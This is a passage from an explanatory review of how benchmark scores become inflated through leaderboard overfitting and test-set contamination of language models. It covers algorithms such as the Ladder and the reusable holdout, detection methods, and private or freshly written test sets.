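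Many hosts also cap the number of submissions, k. Hardt's attack gains accuracy in proportion to √k, so halving the submissions reduces the gain by only about 30%. Five submissions a day for three months still allow 450, enough for the attack to score 61% on 4,000 public labels. The cap also gives honest teams fewer chances to test their ideas, and dishonest teams can get around it with extra accounts, as Baidu's team did on the ImageNet benchmark. The organisers of the medical imaging challenge ToothFairy2, quoted by Cioppa and colleagues, counted only each team's latest submission. They later found several accounts with identical scores across many classes and test cases, which independently trained models would be very unlikely to produce. When the account holders did not reply, the organisers removed the duplicates.

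Only very coarse rounding of scores stops the random-vector attack. Blum and Hardt prove in *The Ladder* that the attack still succeeds if reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of public labels. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points. At the time, Kaggle rounded to 0.00001, which would stop the attack only with more than ten billion public labels. Rounding coarsely enough to stop the attack also hides the improvements of a point or less that teams near the top are usually trying to make.

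### Reporting only real improvements

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that updates a team's score only when it has clearly improved. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps each team's best loss so far, R, and a step size η:

1. Compute the loss of the new submission on the public labels.
2. If it is lower than R by more than η, replace R with the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise leave R unchanged.
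4. Show R to the team.

Changing a single label now reveals nothing, because it changes the score by less than η. Random vectors reveal very little, because only about seven of 700 would be expected to beat all earlier ones by any margin, and the team learns only that the others weren't clear improvements.

This also explains why the guarantee holds for any strategy. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and η is 0.01, R can improve only about 100 times, and each time it takes one of about 100 values. The team learns nothing else, however often it submits. This limits the number of different models that the feedback could lead it to, and standard statistics can bound the error over a limited list of models. With a suitable η, the displayed score differs from the true loss of the team's best submission by at most a constant times

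(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

with high probability. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below a constant times √(log(k)/n).

The bound is more useful for showing how the error grows with the number of submissions than for predicting its size. If the constant is 1, the bound for 4,000 labels and 700 submissions is 15 percentage points, which is worse than the 13 points that Hardt's attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. But after a million submissions the bound is only 18 points, while on an ordinary leaderboard the contestant could have found every label. The guarantee requires a bounded loss, so a host that uses log-loss would have to limit how much a single case can add to the loss.

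In practice the Ladder did much better than its bound. Blum and Hardt attacked it with random vectors on 4,000 public labels, using the more effective strategy of combining only the vectors that had improved the displayed score. The remaining error was no more than luck would produce among that many random vectors. Their version of the Ladder set its own step size by requiring a new submission to beat the old one by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences in loss. They also recomputed the rankings of a real Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. In the top ten, three entries changed places on the public leaderboard and two on the private one, and these differences were not statistically significant.

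Honest contestants can no longer see small improvements. If a team's new model disagrees with its old one on 5% of 4,000 cases, the new model has to get about 14 more cases right than the old one before the score changes. Until then, the team can't tell a slight improvement from a failure. Several small improvements can still add up to a visible one, but the team has to use its own data to choose them.

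The Ladder also assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) shows that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds, so ten accounts require ten times the data. To avoid this assumption, Blum and Hardt suggest that the host run one Ladder for each leaderboard rank instead of one for each team.

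### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and others approached the same problem from data analysis, where researchers keep testing new hypotheses on the same held-out data. Their algorithm, which they analyse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), compares a model's performance on the training data with its performance on the hidden data:

1. Compute the model's average score on both sets.
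2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added, report the training score.
3. Otherwise report the hidden score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

An analyst whose model does equally well on both sets gets back a number they could have calculated themselves. They learn about the hidden data only when they have overfitted, and the noise limits how much they learn. *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (Feldman, 2015) describes these as the method's two key ideas. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of adaptive questions that n hidden cases can support is proportional to n with ordinary reuse and to n² with the reusable holdout. Ignoring constants, 4,000 cases would support 4,000 questions with ordinary reuse and 16 million with the reusable holdout.

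This method has drawbacks for a contest. Noise can reverse the order of two close entries, and the host also needs each model's predictions on the training data. The method is also better suited to models whose training score is informative. A large neural network may fit its training data almost perfectly. Nearly every submission then exceeds the threshold and uses up the budget, even if its developers did nothing wrong.

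### Why so little overfitting turns up

Roelofs and colleagues found surprisingly little overfitting in the 120 Kaggle contests they studied, given how easy the attacks are. One contest had 35,247 submissions and still showed no large effect. Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps between public and private leaderboard scores. The organisers of one had not split the data randomly, three had very few test cases, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 test cases and doubt that limiting reuse of the test set makes results much more reliable.

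Large test sets are part of the explanation. The contest with 35,247 submissions had 249,344 public labels. Even a team that used 200 submissions only for Hardt's attack would have reached just 50.9% accuracy on that many yes-or-no labels. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a speech recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public cases, and private scores among its top tenth of submissions still tended to be slightly higher than public ones.

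Another reason is that contestants submit similar models. Suppose a team has 200 equally good variants of a model, and for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 5% of 4,000 public cases. If chance otherwise affects each variant's score independently, the best public score will be about 0.7 percentage points too high. With 200 unrelated models that are each 80% accurate, it would be 1.7 points too high. Picking the best of many variants therefore helps only a little in a typical contest, although it can matter more on smaller or noisier tests. Some companies picked the best of their private variants this way on the chatbot ranking Chatbot Arena.

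Blum and Hardt suggest, as a third explanation, that contestants may use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best. If so, they are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. The Kaggle data neither confirm nor rule this out, but they do show some adaptation, since the gaps between public and private scores were closest to what chance alone would produce for teams' first submissions and furthest from it for the top tenth of submissions.

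These explanations all concern contestants trying to build good models. Kaggle contestants also knew that a separate private part would decide the prize, so they had little reason to attack the public one. The study is good evidence that ordinary model building does not overfit much when such a private part exists, but weak evidence about a benchmark where the reported score is the final result and a company can advertise it. An average over thousands of submissions would also hardly change if one contestant did what Whitehill did.

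### Ten thousand scores on a hundred tasks

The ARC Prize is one such case. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) explains that the first version had 100 fully private tasks, on which the organisers reported the best results. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on these tasks, and Cioppa and colleagues note that the organisers considered this a real risk of overfitting.

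Hardt's attack would fail here, because a random grid is almost never correct and contestants submit programs without seeing the hidden tasks. Selecting the best of many entries is the greater danger. If 10,000 independent programs could each solve 40% of such tasks, the best would score nearly 60% on these 100 by luck. Real entries are often variations on each other, so the true effect must be much smaller, but nobody can measure it without fresh tasks. A contestant could also probe deliberately, for example by submitting a program that leaves a task it can solve unanswered whenever another hidden task has a certain feature. The contestant would learn from the drop in score that the feature was there.

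The organisers have since separated feedback from final scoring. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has 120 semi-private tasks for the live leaderboard and 120 private tasks for the final ranking. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries that year. That was more entries than had raised concern about the old set, but the live scores came from tasks that did not decide the prizes. The winner solved 24% of the private tasks. The 2026 contest works the same way. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper by contestants, explains that each run covers both sets, but it could report only the team's semi-private score in November. The ARC Prize rules also require contestants to publish their solutions before they receive an official private score, so other people can check the code for probing.

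Commercial models need a different arrangement, because testing them means sending the tasks to the companies' servers. ARC Prize uses only the semi-private tasks for this and requires the companies not to retain them. Under its policy, companies should also not expect to tune their models repeatedly against its evaluations. ARC Prize releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers made the public set a small demonstration that deliberately leaves out some of what the hidden tasks test.

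They also watch the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models become good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets.

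## Test questions in a model's training data

ARC Prize can keep its private tasks off the web, but most language-model benchmarks are public files, and developers collect training text from the web. Training contamination means that a model's training data contain test questions or answers, word for word or rephrased. It can raise a model's score without any feedback from a leaderboard, and the developers may not know that it has happened.

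### How test questions get in

In the simplest case, someone posts a benchmark's questions on a web page, or the solutions in a public code repository, and a crawler collects them. If organisers build a benchmark from existing material, the answers may have been in training data before the benchmark existed.

Training and test questions can also come from the same pool. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) drew a logic test and part of its training data from one collection of puzzles. The researchers' script checked the other sources for overlap but skipped this one because they assumed it was used only for testing. A later check found that 175 of the 450 test questions (38.9%) shared a run of 13 words with the training data.

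Synthetic data are a third route, because developers often use a language model to rewrite existing questions as new training examples. This is how GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, got into the training data of Soofi S, an open model that a German consortium released in July 2026. One of the model's training datasets was supposed to contain paraphrases of training questions from 25 benchmarks. Shortly after the release, people examining the published data found paraphrased GPQA test questions in English and machine-translated German. Some of these questions came from GPQA Diamond, the subset on which developers usually report results.

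Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, trace the error to the label on GPQA's test set. GPQA has no training questions, and its whole test set is on the hosting site Hugging Face under the default label "train". The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the test set in the training data. The same error added three other benchmarks, but the consortium did not use them to evaluate the model.

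The model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during the training phase that included these questions. The rise alerted no one because it was gradual and because the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose by 18.3 points in the same phase. At launch, the consortium reported a 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond over an Nvidia model with the same architecture (The Decoder, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, 2026). It has since withdrawn its GPQA scores, without estimating how much the leak had raised them. It now checks every dataset against a list of genuine training sets and searches the final training data for text that overlaps with its tests. The list fixes the cause of the leak, but the search alone would probably have missed many of these questions, since a paraphrase or a German translation shares few word sequences with the original.

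The second case from July 2026 is Grok 4.5, which the coding-software company Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the company's codebase, which gives the model an advantage on its benchmark, CursorBench. Cursor wrote that "the exact impact is unclear", left the score out of the announcement and removed the snapshot from the data for future models. A chart caption on Cursor's product page nevertheless listed CursorBench among the results. A codebase can contain the solution to a task without containing the question, so a search for the test questions might not have found this leak. Keeping a benchmark inside a company also doesn't protect it if the same company collects the training data.

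Training data can contain equivalents of test questions even when nothing has leaked, because people keep inventing the same exercises. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3. For about three quarters of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, they found at least one training text that posed or solved an equivalent problem.

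### Searching the training data

A developer who has the training data can look for the test questions directly. The usual method splits each question into overlapping runs of n words, called n-grams, and flags every training text that contains one of them. Short runs produce false alarms. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports 11,874 matches between its training data and the SWE-bench software tasks, all from standard testing code in a single task. It kept those texts and removed 4,187 other examples, but acknowledges that such filters cannot rule out all leakage. Longer runs produce fewer false alarms but miss reworded questions.

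To catch reworded questions, Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Because many close matches only share a topic, a language model then judged whether the closest ones were the same problem. The search also found exact copies, which a plain text search should have caught. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic word for word, and Olmo 3's developers had reported scores on that benchmark.

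Outsiders can rarely run either search because they usually lack the training data, so they rely on developers to report overlap. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that developers had published no overlap statistics for most models.

To make the search easier, the organiser can put a canary string, a unique piece of text such as a long random code, in every test file. Developers can then delete any document that contains it, and outsiders can check whether a finished model reproduces it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for canary strings and password protection for test files that organisers post online. The string protects only copies that still contain it. People who quote a question on a forum usually leave it out, and so would a program that paraphrases questions. A model that reproduces the string has almost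 certainly trained on a file that contained it, but failure to reproduce it is weak evidence that the test stayed out of the training data.

*DyePack* (2025) describes a marker that shows up in a model's answers. The organiser adds fake questions that contain trigger phrases and gives each trigger a randomly chosen answer. A model can learn these answers only from the test file. With eight triggers and ten possible answers each, a model that wasn't trained on the file would match all eight about once in 100 million times. But the organiser has to add the fake questions before publishing the file, and a developer who wants to cheat can try to filter them out.

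### Testing the finished model

Without access to the training data, an auditor can only look for signs of test questions in the model's behaviour. One method gives the model the first half of a test question and checks whether it can write the second half. A correct completion at most suggests that the model trained on the question, since the first half often makes the rest easy to guess. Models can also fail to reproduce questions they trained on.

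*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter version. The researchers gave base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next test questions in order, with their answers and a typo from the original file. None of this text was in its input, so guessing cannot explain it. The researchers counted a question only if the model reproduced all of it and the reference answer. By this standard, ERNIE recited 96.3% of HumanEval, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The method misses paraphrases and questions a model has learned but does not recite.

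The researchers also found traces in a finished agent, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task is to write a harmonisation in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges specified. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included the four ranges specified only in the hidden grading tests. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. These counts come from an automatic judge, and some of the rules may have been good guesses, since vocal ranges are textbook material. Guessing is a less likely explanation for an earlier result by Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule and found that the model still followed the old rule.

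Likelihood tests use the probability a model assigns to each word of a text. If these probabilities are unusually high for the test questions, the model may have trained on those questions. One version, Min-K% Prob, averages only the least likely words, because a text that is new to the model usually contains a few words with very low probability. But simple or often-quoted text also gets high probabilities, so the auditor needs to compare the test questions with similar ones that the model has definitely not seen.

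Order tests avoid this problem. The order of questions in a published file is usually arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should not favour it. An auditor compares the probability the model gives the file in its published order with the probabilities it gives, say, 999 random orders. The published order would have the highest probability by chance only one time in 1,000. The test doesn't work if the developer shuffled the questions before training or if they appeared on separate pages in the training data. Like likelihood tests, it needs word probabilities, which many commercial providers don't fully disclose.

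Another method, which needs only the model's answers, is to ask the same question many times and treat nearly identical answers as a sign of memorisation. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, deliberately contaminated small models and found that this method did no better than chance in most conditions and worked only when the models had memorised text word for word. Likelihood tests did better wherever any method worked, but the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that they too become less reliable on paraphrases. *DVD* (2026) reports that training only on reworded questions greatly inflated scores and that common detectors failed to catch it.

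Contamination is even harder to detect in models that reason at length before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half the questions of six benchmarks and tried ten detectors on them. At first, some detectors could tell the two halves apart fairly well, but all of them got worse after the models went through ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the models' scores stayed inflated. In another setting, nearly all the detectors performed close to chance. One reason is that the trained models had also become more confident on the half they had not seen, which removed the contrast that detectors rely on. A clean result from these detectors is therefore little evidence that a reasoning model hasn't trained on the test.

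### A newly written twin

Another approach is to measure the inflation directly with new questions that match the old ones. The best-known example is GSM1k, modeled on GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 2,108 new problems without help from language models. Reviewers discarded problems with errors or disputed answers, and the team removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, leaving 1,205 problems.

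A twin benchmark is useful only if it is as hard as the original. When other annotators saw four GSM8k problems and one from the new test, GSM1k, they identified the new problem 21.8% of the time; guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, which cannot have included GSM8k, did about equally well on both tests.

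The worst newer models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. With around 1,200 questions in each test set and an accuracy near 80%, the difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a gap of 2 points but not one of 8. The Phi and Mistral model families had gaps at almost every size, but the leading models of the time had almost none.

A model may score higher on GSM8k than on new problems written to match it because it memorised test questions, or because its developer trained it on thousands of similar problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each model's gap between the two scores with the probability it assigned to the GSM8k questions. Models that assigned the questions a higher probability tended to have larger gaps (Spearman's r² = 0.36), which suggests that memorisation explains part of the gap but not all of it.

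Paraphrasing the old questions is a much easier way to make a twin. Newer models are both more capable and more exposed to old benchmarks, so either factor could explain a difference in scores between models. To avoid this problem, Xiao and Cheng compared each model's scores on the original questions with its own scores on paraphrases. But a model like Soofi S, which was trained on paraphrases, might do just as well on another paraphrase as on the original.

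Changing what a question asks avoids this but can change its difficulty. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. Nobody can tell how much of that drop comes from harder tasks without testing both versions on people or on models that cannot have seen the originals, as was done for GSM1k.

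### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each of which is to fix a real bug from one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had checked the tasks, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 for two reasons.

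Many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had asked for. A model that failed all of the faulty tasks, which number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%.

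The other reason was contamination. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's staff considered almost impossible. In one task, which involved the Django software, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 knew the answers and could have given them away, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. The audit is convincing evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much this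 raised their scores, because OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, which gives a rough idea of how much memory could have added to GPT-5.2's score.

The two problems made each other worse, because a faulty test that demands an unmentioned name rejects correct solutions that use a different name but accepts one remembered from training. On the hardest tasks, the benchmark therefore partly measured models' exposure to the solutions in training. The same check on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced an original repair in full. OpenAI later withdrew this recommendation too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because of faulty tasks rather than contamination.

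### How much seeing a question helps

Some researchers doubt that contamination matters much once models are strong. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 did equally well on GSM8k and GSM1k, its newly written counterpart. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favoured the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that did equally well on both tests, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

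Arithmetic supports them as far as easy questions are concerned, since a model that already solves 95% of a benchmark can gain at most five points from a leak. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base is a useful test of this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates scores with every recited question marked wrong, which reduces ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last of four models. But that assumes ERNIE could not have solved any of the recited questions by itself. The published figures also allow a less drastic calculation, of its success on the questions it did not recite:

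| Benchmark | Share recited | Score on all questions | Score on questions not recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 97% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 86% |

If ERNIE had not seen the remaining questions, and they were as hard as the others, the leak added about five points on GSM8K and very little on the other two benchmarks. ERNIE may well have trained on the remaining questions without reciting them, which would make these estimates too low. HumanEval's 100% is based on only six questions. Still, the drop to last place probably exaggerates the effect of the leak.

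The gain also depends on how often and when the questions appear in training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the score. At around 100 copies the score rose sharply, and with the most copies it reached its ceiling. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so a modern model, which may have thousands of times as many parameters, could need far fewer copies for its score to rise.

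*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that further training on fresh text erased much of what models had gained from leaked questions, although questions repeated 144 times still had a measurable effect at the end. A few copies in an early web crawl may therefore do little harm. Questions that enter late, when developers train on small sets of selected examples, have much less text to dilute them. When Wang and colleagues added test questions with worked solutions at that stage, one model's average score over six benchmarks was 8.8 points higher than after the same kind of training without them.

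Seeing rephrased test questions late in training can also help a model answer questions it has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. But training on one benchmark usually did not improve scores on related ones. The model had apparently learned to solve MuSR's particular kind of puzzle, a skill that goes beyond memorising answers but is narrower than the general reasoning that people take the score to measure. Contamination in ordinary training probably has a smaller effect. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the stage with the copied puzzles, and some of those 4.5 points may be real improvement, since the previous stage had added 10.4 points without any copies.

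The counter-argument therefore holds for questions that a model could have solved anyway, but not for the hardest ones, such as the 31 nearly impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These hardest questions separate leading models from each other. The inflation can also differ between models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that removing the contaminated logic questions changed the scores of its different model versions by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

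## Keeping test questions secret or new

Contamination is hard to detect once a model has trained on a test, so many organisers try to prevent it. They can keep the questions secret or use questions that had no public answer when developers finished their systems. An organiser can reuse a secret test for years and compare new scores with old ones, but everyone else has to trust the answer key. With new questions, the organiser can publish everything after the contest, but then needs more questions for the next round, which may be harder or easier than the last set.

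### Who can still see a secret test

The safest arrangement is hosted scoring, in which contestants submit their program and the organiser runs it offline on its own machines and reports only the score. Contestants never see the questions, although repeated scores still reveal a little about them.

Companies rarely hand over their leading models, so the organiser has to send the questions to the company, as ARC Prize does with its semi-private tasks. The organiser has no practical way to check that the company doesn't keep the questions. The company doesn't get the answers, but it could pay experts to work them out.

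Some people must know even secret questions, including the question writers, the reviewers and the organiser's staff, and sometimes the funder does too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a benchmark of 338 very hard mathematics problems, of which 12 are public. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Readers therefore learn little from the label "private" until the organiser lists who has had access.

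Each test of a commercial model exposes the questions again. Organisers can limit the damage by keeping separate public, semi-private and private sets, as ARC Prize does, and releasing them in stages. If they suspect that the semi-private set has leaked, they can publish it and replace it with part of the private set.

### Questions without a public answer

The table compares five contests and benchmarks that rely on new questions.

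| Contest | Who has the answers when systems are fixed | Number of questions | What changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP (protein structures) | The laboratories that determined the structures, if they have finished | Up to about 100 per round | Which proteins laboratories are working on |
| K Prize (software bugs) | Nobody, in most cases | However many suitable bugs people report and fix in time | The projects and the bugs |
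| AIMO Prize (olympiad mathematics) | The problem authors and organisers | 50 for the final ranking | The difficulty, and the code contestants start from |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Nobody outside the programming contests | About 1,000 in total | The range of dates |
| Metaculus (forecasting), spring 2026 | Nobody | 297, of which professionals answered 99 | The events, the bots and the models behind them |

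CASP has tested predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about unpublished structures that they have determined or soon will. Contestants receive each protein's amino acid sequence and must predict its structure before the answer becomes public. This keeps the answer out of every database, but the structure of a closely related protein may already be in one, which makes the task much easier. The assessors therefore group proteins by difficulty, which also makes rounds somewhat easier to compare.

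The K Prize goes further by collecting its questions after the submission deadline. Konwinski's team adapted the method used to build SWE-bench, which turns bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub into test tasks (Konwinski, 2024, *Konwinski Prize*). The first round had 616 teams, and Konwinski planned to announce its winners on June 11, 2025 (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). Submissions closed on March 12, and the organisers used only bugs reported after that deadline. Each task also needs a finished repair, so the test can include only bugs that developers fixed within the collection period, which are probably easier than average.

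The best K Prize entry scored 7.5%, far below the top scores on SWE-bench at the time. Not all of the difference can be attributed to contamination. *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* reports that entries ran offline with limited computing power, which favoured smaller, open models.

For the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, people write new problems, and the organisers keep them secret until the end, but good problems take a lot of work to write. With 50 problems and a success rate of 50%, a score has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the difference between scores from two rounds has a standard error of 10 points, even if the problems are equally hard. Contestants in later rounds can also start from earlier solutions. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* that one gold-medal entry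 in the second round reused code from the winner of the first. Contests are supposed to advance a field this way, but it makes a higher score in a later round weak evidence of how much the later team contributed.

Research-level problems are even scarcer. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the best AI model had scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems. With only 10 problems, that score has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

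LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests along with their publication dates, so evaluators can score a model on only the problems published after its training data end. This method relies on the developer's stated cutoff date and doesn't rule out equivalent problems in the training data, such as those that Spiesberger and colleagues found. To compare two models, an evaluator has to use problems newer than both cutoffs. If 40 suitable problems appear each month and the newer model's data ended three months ago, 120 problems are available. At 80% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

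### Forecasts and open problems

Forecasting contests give the strongest guarantee against leakage, because the events have not happened yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI bots with professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a round in which 173 bots forecast events between January and May 2026, such as Tesla's first-quarter vehicle deliveries. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with either team being 6 points better.

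Both teams answer the same questions, so the comparison within a season is fair. Comparing seasons is harder:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots' deficit more than doubled between late 2024 and mid-2025, even though language models were improving. The bots probably didn't become worse forecasters, so most of that change was probably due to different questions, different teams or chance. The later improvement is larger and has lasted for two seasons, so a large part of it is probably real.

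*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, criticizes the Metaculus contests on the grounds that a contest that has to finish within months can't ask about events years away. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by human experts, but the criticism is correct.

Contestants can also copy a good public estimate, even when nobody knows the answer. ForecastBench, another forecasting benchmark, shows forecasters the current market price for some questions. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A bot that repeated the price would therefore have ranked above most of the other forecasters. Nothing would have leaked, but the score would not measure the bot's own judgement.

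ForecastBench also shows how a scale can drift. Its human experts, known as superforecasters, have had the same adjusted score since July 2024, but their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used for rescaling changed. A reader who compares index values from different dates to assess claims such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* could therefore mistake the rescaling for a change in skill.

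In mathematics, an organiser can avoid the wait by using open problems and having a program check the proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, so the organiser needs no answer key. In the first run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none.

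That result shows how demanding the format is. The test couldn't distinguish between the four models that scored zero, and it requires a skill that mathematicians rarely need. One AI-generated proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The problems won't stay new, either. Epoch AI (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by late October 2026, although no model it had tested had training data recent enough to include a solution. It plans to test each later model only on problems that were still unsolved at the model's training cutoff. Those problems will probably be harder than the original 68, so evaluators will have to recalculate older models' scores on them.

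### Whether private benchmarks last longer

Even a test that never leaks stops being useful for comparing the best systems once they all get about the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation. In this study, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML, they measured it for 60 language-model benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the highest and the fifth-highest score by its estimated standard error. They called the result R and calculated the index

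exp(−R²),

which is near 1 when noise could explain the gap and near 0 when the top models are clearly apart.

The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Benchmark age and test set size predicted the index most consistently. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the 56 public benchmarks and the 4 private ones, and they advise organisers not to rely on private test sets alone to prevent saturation.

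With only four private benchmarks, the study could hardly have found a statistically significant difference. Even if all 29 saturated benchmarks had been public, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold, because chance would produce that split about 6% of the time if secrecy had no effect. The study also used a single snapshot of each leaderboard instead of tracking benchmarks over time, so it is only indirect evidence about how fast they saturate.

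Saturation alone doesn't show that answers have leaked. Top scores bunch together when answers leak to every developer, but also when every leading model has learned the skill. Even perfect secrecy would not prevent the second outcome, nor should it. The study therefore shows that hiding the questions does not reliably keep a benchmark difficult. To test whether hiding them prevents leaks from inflating scores, researchers would need matched sets of hidden and public questions, like GSM1k and GSM8k.

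How many benchmarks count as saturated depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if a test of n questions had only √n. A test of 1,000 questions then counts as about 32. The table shows the published index for three benchmarks and what it would be with all n questions:

| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth | Index with √n | Index with n |
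|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |

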